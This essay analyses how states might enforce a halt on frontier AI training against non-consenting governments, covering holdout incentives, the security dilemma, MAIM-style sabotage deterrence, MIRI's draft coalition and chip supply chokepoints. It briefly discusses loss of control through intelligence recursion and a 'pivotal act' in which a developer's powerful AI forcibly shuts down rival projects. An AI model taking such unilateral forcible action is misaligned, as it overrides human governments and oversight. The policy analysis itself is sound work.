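# Enforcing a halt on AI development without unanimous consent, and without its being taken for an attack

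## What a halt without consent is, and why it could be taken for an attack

Companies train the most capable AI systems by running a learning program over huge quantities of data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some researchers, executives and politicians fear that this work will lead to superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. One remedy under discussion is a halt, which would stop AI training or research above an agreed limit and let work below it continue. The limit can be an amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that chips perform.

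States could agree to a halt by treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and some would probably stay out. The members would then have to either leave AI projects in those states alone or stop them against their owners' will. Trying to stop them could look like an act of war and perhaps start a war.

### Who stops whom

In the simplest case, a state stops itself. The closest examples from 2026 come from companies. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training, the first large stage of building its next model, until at least January. Nobody would mistake such a pause for an attack, because the people who lose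 by it also made the decision. For the same reason, they can end it whenever they like.

A government can also stop a developer on its own territory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for such powers in an essay of 30 November 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including audits, evaluators with employee-like access to the companies, and a speed limit on AI systems' part in building their successors. In Diario TI's summary, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed outside bodies could block a model's training or deployment, and a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A company might resent such an order, but it could usually appeal to a court, and foreign governments would have little reason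 to feel threatened.

When one state acts to make another stop an AI project, the enforcing state has no police in the halted state, and the halted state need not accept any court that the enforcing state proposes. The available enforcement actions range from withholding chips to using military force. A foreign government that cuts a data centre's power may be committing an act of war, even though the data centre's own government could order the same cut as regulation.

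A halt without consent, in the strict sense, is one imposed on a non-party, a state that never accepted the agreement's terms. A state that joins an agreement with enforcement terms has accepted them in advance, even if it protests when they are enforced. Suppose a coalition, meaning the states that have joined an agreement and act together, asks a government to close a private laboratory, and the government declines. The coalition can then reach the laboratory only by acting against the state that protects it, so a domestic matter becomes a foreign one.

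### Why some states would refuse

A state can refuse because it expects to gain from everyone else's restraint. Suppose that *n* states each run a dangerous project. Each project brings its owner a benefit *B* and adds *r* to the probability of a catastrophe that would cost every state *L*. A state that stops gives up *B* and reduces its own expected loss by only *rL*, although it does every other state the same favour. Whenever

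*rL* < *B* < *nrL*

all the states do better if everyone stops than if nobody does, and each does better still if it alone carries on. With ten states, a one per cent risk from each project, a catastrophe that costs 1,000 and a benefit of 50, every state ends up at −50 if all continue and at 0 if all stop. A lone holdout gets 40, and each of the nine states that stopped loses 10 in expectation because of it. This is the holdout problem.

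The numbers are only illustrative, and the assumption that *B* is fixed is probably too optimistic. A state that keeps training after its rivals stop has no competition at the frontier, so the reward for refusing may grow as more states join the agreement.

Holdouts of this kind know the danger and impose it on others. But *r* is a belief, and governments differ on it. A government that puts *r* at one in ten thousand would see an expected loss of 1 from all ten projects together, against a benefit of 50. It would gain nothing even from a perfect, universal halt, and its officials would think the coalition either mistaken or dishonest. If instead every government thought that a single superintelligence project would very probably kill everyone, *rL* would exceed *B* and no sane government would need to be forced. So the more catastrophic the risk, the more a refusal must come from disagreement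 about the risk rather than from free-riding. This matters for enforcement because penalties can change a free-rider's calculation, while a doubter may need evidence first, but the two behave alike when seen from outside.

Uncertainty about rivals is another reason to carry on. OpenAI complained in November that it had paused at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, NDTV Profit reported. This is the company's own account, but the complaint is a natural one for anybody who stops first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, made a similar argument about states. He said China had "already rejected" a slowdown and the United States would have no way to verify a Chinese promise anyway, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

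### Where governments and developers stood in late 2026

Governments were far from unanimous. Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, had already reported in September that Washington would press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

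The Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, sounded more willing. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two men's positions. According to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that they had also set up a dialogue on "super intelligence". Neither step limits what AI either country may train.

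Smaller AI powers pushed harder. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that international frameworks were overdue, and Britain's, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes G20 leaders will adopt in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Britain would build a regulatory "coalition of the willing" around such ideas, but that it cannot match the United States or China in computing power or number of developers. A British-led coalition would therefore start with little AI development of its own to halt, and without commitments from the United States and China, the two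 states that matter most.

The leading developers wanted limits but disagreed about who should set them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raise that limit as safety methods improve. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted limits set by law. Diario TI notes that neither company asked for development to stop.

### State N

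In a fictional case, State N has not joined the agreement and has 10,000 H100-equivalents in one facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The coalition suspects N of an undeclared training run.

Assuming the chips work at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the facility can perform about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, or about 10²⁵ a month. The coalition does not know whether the run exists, how large it is or what N wants from it, and the same chips could be serving a finished model to the public. N has not broken a promise either, because as a non-party it never agreed to declare anything. The coalition calls N's conduct "undeclared", but N may regard it as ordinary privacy.

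### The security dilemma

Suppose the coalition begins to prepare. Chip suppliers cancel N's orders. Satellites pass over the facility more often, and N's engineers find foreign software in the systems that cool it. The coalition's officials want to prevent a catastrophe, but N's generals see what they would expect in the weeks before an attack. They move some of the chips to a bunker, place air defences around the rest and tell the engineers to hurry. The coalition takes moving the chips as proof that N had something to hide.

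International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. A step that one state takes for its own safety looks threatening to others, and their responses leave everybody less safe. This can happen even if nobody lies or wants a war. The dilemma also applies to both sides, because N may have begun training out of fear of the coalition's own AI.

Halting an AI project seems especially prone to this problem. The enforcing state would use much the same tools to prevent a catastrophe as to cripple a competitor, and success would achieve both at once. If it then keeps training its own models, N is left permanently behind, whatever the motive. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China while Trump speaks openly of leading and winning. If the United States later withheld chips for safety alone, years of such policy and rhetoric would give China reason to doubt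 that motive.

The public quarrels of September 2026 partly support this. In his first essay on slowing AI, Amodei called for cooperation with China on a global pace and also for continued limits on China's access to chips. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", Associated Press reported. That reading was hostile but had some basis, since Amodei did want China slowed. An account linked to Chinese state media then said that before serious talks, the United States must show that safety rules bind its own companies equally. Trump warned that regulating AI would help China. People on each side thus thought restraint would benefit the other. They were all reacting to essays and speeches, and nobody knows how Beijing or Washington would respond to a foreign operation inside a data centre, though neither would start from trust.

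"Attack" has both a legal and an everyday sense here. In law, aggression is a state's use of armed force against another state in violation of the UN Charter, while in ordinary speech it is any hostile first move. Refusing to sell chips to N is not a use of armed force, but N's leaders could still see it as the start of a campaign and retaliate, so an enforcing state could end up in a war even if it acted lawfully at every step.

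Whether anyone should coerce N at all depends on how likely enforcement is to lead to war and how likely N's project, left alone, is to lead to something worse. Nobody knows either probability well. Someone who puts the chance of that worse outcome near zero has no reason to risk war, but someone who thinks it is substantial will look for ways to make war less likely, starting with what N has been told to expect.

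### Threat and assurance

A demand to stop includes a threat to harm any party that carries on. The threat works only if the demand also includes a credible assurance that a party that complies will not be harmed further, and this assurance is easy to neglect.

Let *B* be what N gains by continuing and *C* the cost of the coalition's punishment. N's leaders put the probability of punishment at *p* if they defy the demand, and at *q* if they comply. Defiance is then worth *B* − *pC* to them, and compliance is worth −*qC*. They comply only if

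(*p* − *q*)*C* > *B*

With a benefit of 10, a punishment of 50 and *p* = 0.6, the left side is 25 if N's leaders put *q* at 0.1, so they stop. If they put *q* at 0.5, the left side is only 5 and they continue, although the threat is as strong as before. The coalition would have to more than double the punishment to make them stop. If N expects the same treatment whatever it does, *p* equals *q* and no punishment is severe enough. A strike that also destroyed the project would make defiance less attractive, but N would still do better to continue and hope that the strike never came.

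The problem is that *p* and *q* tend to rise together. Warships off N's coast make punishment more believable, but they are just as useful against an N that has complied. Compliance may also weaken N, leaving it to rely on the coalition's goodwill for a promise it could previously have enforced. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, faces the same problem.

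The coalition could lower *q* by telling N which computing it may keep and which penalties would end on which day. Its members could also accept the same limit on their own projects, under inspection. That would be persuasive because they would be giving up a good deal, which a state that only wanted to get ahead of N would not do.

### What "predictable" requires

Enforcement is predictable when every state, including N, knows beforehand what is prohibited, who decides whether a state has violated the prohibition and how, which measures may follow, and what would end them. If N does not know what is prohibited, it cannot tell whether its next training run will trigger enforcement. If nobody knows how violations will be determined, a single rival's accusation seems to carry as much weight as a finding by the whole coalition. If the list of measures is open-ended, N's generals are left to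 plan for the worst one they can imagine, and they may do so as soon as the first chip order is cancelled. Without terms for ending the measures, the assurance is empty because N does not know what it could do to stop them.

By this standard the proposals of late 2026 fell well short. Diario TI points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the company's figures either, because they come from its internal code, and a limit that only one competitor can measure would not reassure N. Amodei's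 plan has a clearer decision-maker and a definite waiting period, but it is designed for domestic law. Burnham's four safeguards, as IBTimes UK describes them, include no measure against a state that declines to sign.

Predictability has drawbacks too. Once N knows the limit, it can train just below it. Once it knows the procedure, it can split its 10,000 chips among several sites before anyone votes. The coalition's members can no longer quietly overlook a breach by a friend. If they do so even once, N will have good reason to think the rule was only ever meant for N.

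## Agreed enforcement or mutual threats of sabotage

To stop State N's suspected training run, the coalition could write an agreement that specifies the limit, the inspectors and the penalties, and then enforce it on N. Some strategists think states hardly need such an agreement. They argue that the major powers can already wreck each other's AI projects and would do so if frightened enough, so diplomacy only has to manage that fear. Others want states to agree on their threats of sabotage and publish them in advance. Still others want states to promise never to attack each other's AI projects.

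### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which a nuclear attack by either side would have led to the attacker's own destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

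*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from what it calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Its example is 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, their owner would get through a decade of AI development in a year. The owner might develop weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or it might lose control of the AI. Either outcome could destroy the rivals, so they have a strong reason to disable the project first.

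They also have the means, because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and disloyal staff could still reach it. A government that understands this will expect to lose any project that scares its rivals, so it will probably not start one. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, even without a treaty.

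They think the alternatives are worse. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A crash American programme to reach superintelligence first would be easy to see by satellite and would invite the attack it was meant to outrun.

The responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. The proposal treats physical strikes as probably unnecessary. It calls for states to explain this sequence to each other beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited response for the start of a war. They should also build data centres far from cities, open them to inspection and agree not to fortify them. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their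 missile defences so that each stayed open to retaliation. The stand-off is meant to last only while states develop better ways to verify each other's conduct.

N doesn't fit this scheme well. The mutual threats are between superpowers, and for terrorists and small pariah states the authors mainly recommend keeping chips out of their hands. N is an ordinary government that already has its chips and could do little to an American or Chinese project in return, so it would face a one-way threat. Its generals would also worry about what could trigger an attack. The authors write that a state should expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so N would have to satisfy its most nervous rival, perhaps without knowing which one that was.

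### Whether sabotage would deter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants work on superintelligence to stop until somebody can do it safely. One of its researchers, David Abecassis, agrees with Hendrycks that states will not sit by while a rival builds superintelligence, but he doubts that MAIM would restrain anyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* sets out his seven conditions for successful deterrence:

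1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. Its rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits at all.

Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's greatest weakness. An intelligence recursion is about the latest point at which anyone could react, and a project can approach it by small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A model built to write software will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. Foreign intelligence services would have to detect this improvement from outside, when even the developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues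 hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because the threat works only if the threatening state can detect a violation, which may require those inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if other communication fails, states can use early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far.

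The grid example shows that a vague threat can deter an act that everybody already recognises as hostile, but few people yet see a training run that way. If N had to learn the rule from early sabotage, it would be punished before it knew the rule, and its generals could not tell whether the sabotage was a warning or the start of a war.

Abecassis also expects sabotage to slow projects without stopping them. Developers can go back to a saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment programme, probably hit only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotage each other, and both programmes continue more slowly. He admits that the sample is limited. The players also face none of the risks to their country that real leaders would.

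Delay may not be enough, because a state loses little by trying. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, made this point in a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state that gives up its AI programme and a state that loses it to sabotage end up in much the same place. Let *B* be the value of success, *s* the probability that sabotage stops the project for good, and *k* the money wasted plus any further punishment. The state does better to carry on whenever

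(1 − *s*)*B* > *k*

With a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 50, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter. The rivals could raise the loss by threatening targets outside the AI project. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, and that they carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM helps even against a state that races regardless, because that state must spend money on protection instead of research, and because it shows its rivals that it is belligerent if it fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk. The expense is real, but a country that has just heard threats of sabotage may fortify out of fear, as N did when it moved its chips to a bunker, so fortification is poor evidence of belligerence.

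### Seeing what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China cannot watch each other's AI work well enough for MAIM to be safe. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and better use of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, after spending considerably less than American developers did on comparable models, senior American officials said they were surprised. A breakthrough could also come faster than an intelligence service can report it, or in one of many scattered laboratories. A spy who can follow a project closely can also steal from it, and the state being watched cannot tell which he is there to do.

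Arnold fears that Washington might see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Washington might also miss a real rush. Because missing one could be fatal, a frightened government will tend to act on weak evidence, and a rival that knows this has a reason to strike first.

Such a government could be wrong more often than right, even with fairly good analysts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one suspicious build-up in twenty is a real bid for superintelligence, and that analysts flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 build-ups, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If the government sabotaged everything they flagged, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

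Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers. They argue that poor visibility would push frightened states towards early attacks with or without a doctrine, and that their proposals at least add inspections and talks. They are right that visibility would remain poor if every government renounced MAIM, and a treaty that counted chips would miss new algorithms too. Still, a false alarm does more damage when each government has prepared to act on alarms by its own judgement.

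### Whether governments would act

Even a government with good intelligence might do nothing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with the nuclear stand-off it is named after. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and the victim's own missiles will very probably survive to retaliate. They argue that little of this holds for AI. They also doubt that leaders would believe in superintelligence firmly enough to risk a war, when training AI models is normal business and firing missiles at data centres is unthinkable.

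Other states can also deter a would-be saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think Beijing might rather risk American dominance than provoke one. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as evidence that vague deterrence works. If it does, it would also deter some of the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

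Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the security services are already alert. Intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI projects, and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on data centres. Preparing an attack is much easier than ordering one, however. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because MAIM means acting before the danger arrives, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. It does not require the victim to know who was responsible, since a state that expects sabotage from somebody has enough reason to hold back.

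Anonymous sabotage might deter N, but it could not reassure N's leaders that complying would end the attacks. If they do not know who disabled their data centre, they do not know whose demand to meet, and nobody can credibly promise them to stop.

Delaney, one of the critics, later estimated the probability of each step in the chain in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He puts the chance that China expects a near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence at about 70 per cent. If China does expect that, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that it sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplied together, these put the chance of the whole chain at about 25 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's guesses. If they are right, MAIM is too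 unlikely to be called the default, though a one-in-four chance is high enough for a defence ministry to plan for.

### Self-defence or aggression

The RAND critics doubted that the threat of sabotage would work, and they also objected to making it. As Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither power could destroy hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have an obvious threshold for trying. They added that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could prevent the attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what the critics called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the coercive state is the one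 seeking total dominance through superintelligence, and its rivals threaten sabotage to keep some balance of power.

The two sides disagree about whether sabotaging a superintelligence project would be a response to a hostile act or a first strike against legitimate research. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change as officials grasp the danger, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

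They may be right about where opinion is going, but a state that acts before opinion has changed will look like an aggressor to everyone who still holds the old view.

Their argument is strongest against a government that openly seeks dominance. N's government may only want better medicines, but it would still endanger its neighbours if it lost control of its AI. Those neighbours would have good reason to stop it, but "aggressor" is a strange word for a government that is merely reckless, and the legal right of self-defence depends on an armed attack. And if N's project is an act of war, so are the larger projects in the United States and China, and neither country could credibly claim to be the defender.

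Mazarr proposes replacing the threat of sabotage with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also make its society and AI infrastructure hard to knock out. He expects superintelligence to come in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one state a decisive advantage or the other a reason to strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, likewise recommend resilience and want to avoid disrupting American progress.

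This is the most reassuring policy that N could hope for, and if Mazarr is right about gradual progress, it may also be the safest. It offers much less protection against loss of control, because a promise not to interfere would also protect a project that was about to go badly wrong, and resilience helps only against damage that a society can survive. It also conflicts with MAIM, because Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, steps that supporters of MAIM would take as signs of a bid for dominance. If Washington followed his advice while Beijing followed Hendrycks's, each would alarm the other.

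### A coalition with written threats

MIRI accepts coercion but wants states to agree on it first. In 2023 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in *Time* magazine that the members of a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but people could keep using current, safe AI. The plan relies heavily on verification because the members would not trust each other. MIRI's drafts also provide for "protective actions" against prohibited projects, a term that covers cyber operations, seizures and military force. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement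 does not yet exist.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to a defensive military alliance between rivals. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. The essay argues that rivals must set aside old quarrels when the danger is grave enough, and that the United States and China should see superintelligence as such a danger. It rejects pure deterrence because some powerful actors may want superintelligence too badly to be deterred by any threat, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build it. It also rejects the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation, which lets the existing powers keep their weapons, whereas under MIRI's agreement the superpowers would stop as well.

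The comparison to past alliances is better at explaining why rivals might join the coalition than at justifying the coalition to N. Several of the essay's examples begin with an invasion, and N has not invaded anyone. The essay also concedes that superintelligence is not an external enemy in the way that a hostile state is. N's government would see an alliance of the two strongest powers against a technology they accuse N of developing as an alliance against N, and talk of defeating the threat would not reassure it. It might be reassured if the members also restrained themselves, under inspections whose results N could see.

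The case for explicit threats comes largely from the conditions in *Refining MAIM*. Abecassis wants to move the red line earlier, to things outsiders can monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A line that early has to be stated explicitly, because a government might guess that its rivals would attack a fully automated AI research programme, but would never guess that they might attack it for stockpiling chips. A written agreement also removes the circularity over inspections, at least for the members, who admit inspectors as a condition of joining.

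Hendrycks and Khoja see advantages in not spelling out every limit. They point out that courts apply words like "reasonable" every day, and that people still adjust their behaviour to laws that use them. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. No NATO country has published exactly what would lead it to shoot one down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if it expected no response. If a limit is published, however, N knows how far it can safely go.

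But vagueness also frightens a state that complies. In the previous section's example, N carried on when it put the chance of punishment at 0.6 for defiance and 0.5 for compliance. A vague threat could produce those estimates, because N cannot tell whether even a small training run is safe. A written limit might lower the estimate for defiance to 0.5, if N hopes to find a loophole. But if it also lowers the estimate for compliance to 0.1, the extra punishment that N expects for defiance rises from 5 to 20. That is more than the benefit of 10, so N stops. Vagueness is the better choice only where it raises the estimate for defiance by more than the estimate for compliance.

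The two camps are closer in practice than their dispute suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks to clarify red lines, and say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. MIRI, in turn, relies on the threat of force. They disagree mostly about whether a written agreement should come before the threats or develop from them, and about how early to draw the red line.

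### A developer that acts alone

A company might hope to enforce a halt without a treaty or a balance of threats. Some people concerned with AI safety had argued that a team with a safe and very powerful AI should use it to shut down every competing project, which they called a "pivotal act". In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) objected to "forcibly" shutting projects down, even without violence, and counted violations of private property, or threats of them, as force.

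Andrew Critch is mainly concerned with what happens before the act. He argues that a laboratory with such a plan would struggle to hire, that its staff would come to see their neighbours as adversaries, and that other institutions would stop cooperating with it. Rivals can react to the plan years before anyone has an AI able to carry it out. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he prefers to seek the same result through many institutions, each doing part of the work. He expects this to create safer relations between laboratories and armed forces than one laboratory's plan to do it all would.

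A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than those of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that the reader had still left out the harm done by planning the act. Another respondent questioned whether a superintelligence would need to do anything as crude as closing laboratories, since it might gain time in gentler ways.

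Governments were nowhere near a joint halt in late 2026, so the comparison with them is a fair challenge. But a lone developer would still have to deal with them. Its own government would have to tolerate the plan, and foreign governments would see a company about to control everybody else's AI, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by a bid for dominance. The company could promise to use the power once and then give it up, but nobody could make it keep that promise. A state that kept a frontier AI project for itself to police the others would face the same suspicion.

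### What a written structure can and cannot add

Under deterrence alone, each of N's rivals decides for itself what N's data centre means and how to respond. A written agreement could replace these separate judgements with one set of terms, which N could read before buying any chips. The members could also settle among themselves the question on which RAND and Hendrycks disagree. If enough states signed a text that described training above the limit as a danger to all of them, an enforcing state could cite a rule it had accepted for its own laboratories, without waiting for opinion to change.

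N could learn the agreement's terms from the text, but it would still not have signed. Its diplomats could describe the agreement as a private bargain between the states that happened to be ahead in AI.

Some critics doubt that the treaty text could work even for its members. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states are competing over the industrial inputs: computing power, chip factories and talent. Inspectors could probably count chips and factories, so the objection is more about how much a cap would cost than whether one is possible. Unlike a limit on missiles, a limit on computing might cost a civilian economy a great deal, which would give every member a lasting temptation to cheat. The institute also thinks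 that China, being behind in several critical areas, gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. A treaty's text alone will not reassure American officials who share that suspicion.

The agreement also cannot put an enforcer above its two leading members. The coalition could set penalties for N and, with enough support, apply them. But if the United States or China withdrew, the other could do little except make the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and its rival could carry out the same threats in return.

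## Who must take part, and what they can withhold from those who refuse

A halt needs both the United States and China, since either could wreck an agreement by leaving it. It also needs other members if the coalition wants to stop State N by peaceful means. Those means are mostly refusing to sell to N, refusing to buy from it and stopping goods on their way there, so they depend on what the members control.

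### Where the chips are and who makes them

Most AI computing power is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that about 72 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 is there and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips made in China. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives the United States 75 per cent, China 15, the European Union less than 5 and everyone else about 5. China's share looks smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent.

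Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so N's 10,000 are about 0.06 per cent of it. Even Britain, Germany and Japan, once strong in supercomputing, now play marginal roles, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). But if the states outside the United States, China and the EU together hold 5 per cent, they have about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 85 times as many as N. The coalition could tolerate one refusal among them, but probably not twenty.

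The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the American company Nvidia designed the chips that provide about two-thirds of the capacity in use. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Epoch AI also found that four American designers took over 90 per cent of this memory, and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, in 2025, so a newcomer would struggle to find parts even without an embargo.

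China is building its own chip supply chain, but slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 per cent for 2026, falling to 2 per cent in 2027, even on assumptions generous to Huawei. Memory is the main bottleneck, though opinions differ on how far behind China is. Futurum, a firm of technology analysts, estimates in *Escape Velocity* that China is only one generation behind and will have a chance to catch up in 2028.

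These comparisons come from a debate about who will win the AI race, where a 4 per cent share looks small. For a halt, the absolute number matters more. Huawei's output for 2026 could equip 88 facilities like N's, or about one every four days.

### The smallest coalition that could work

A halt that does not rely on force fails if a state outside it can train frontier AI models or sell others the chips to do so. The table applies this test to the states that matter most.

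| State | What it controls | What its refusal would do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 72 per cent of capacity, most chip design, one of three big memory makers | Defeat the halt at once |
| China | About 10 per cent of capacity, its own chip industry | Defeat the halt, because China could keep training and supply others |
| Taiwan | Nearly all fabrication of leading AI chips | Let outsiders buy new chips, unless the United States prevented it |
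| South Korea | Two of three big memory makers | Help outsiders who could also get chips fabricated |
| Netherlands | All extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Let outsiders equip chip factories, over several years |
| Britain | A small share of capacity | Leave a problem that the others could probably contain |

The smallest coalition therefore has five members. MIRI names the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and South Korea belongs with them because it makes memory chips. Germany and Japan nearly qualify, since both supply equipment and materials that chip factories need.

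Perhaps only two of the five, the United States and China, would have to sign. American export rules also cover foreign chips if their makers used American software or machinery, which is how Washington stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020. It could probably secure Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch compliance in the same way, though it would lose some goodwill. This might also avoid a dispute over Taiwan's membership, since Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided that dispute by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and a halt agreement could do the same.

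But nothing the other four could withhold would force the United States to stop, and withholding chips might not stop China either. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China has about two million, 200 times as many as N has. If China could link them all, they would do a month of N's work in under four hours.

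### The United States and China first

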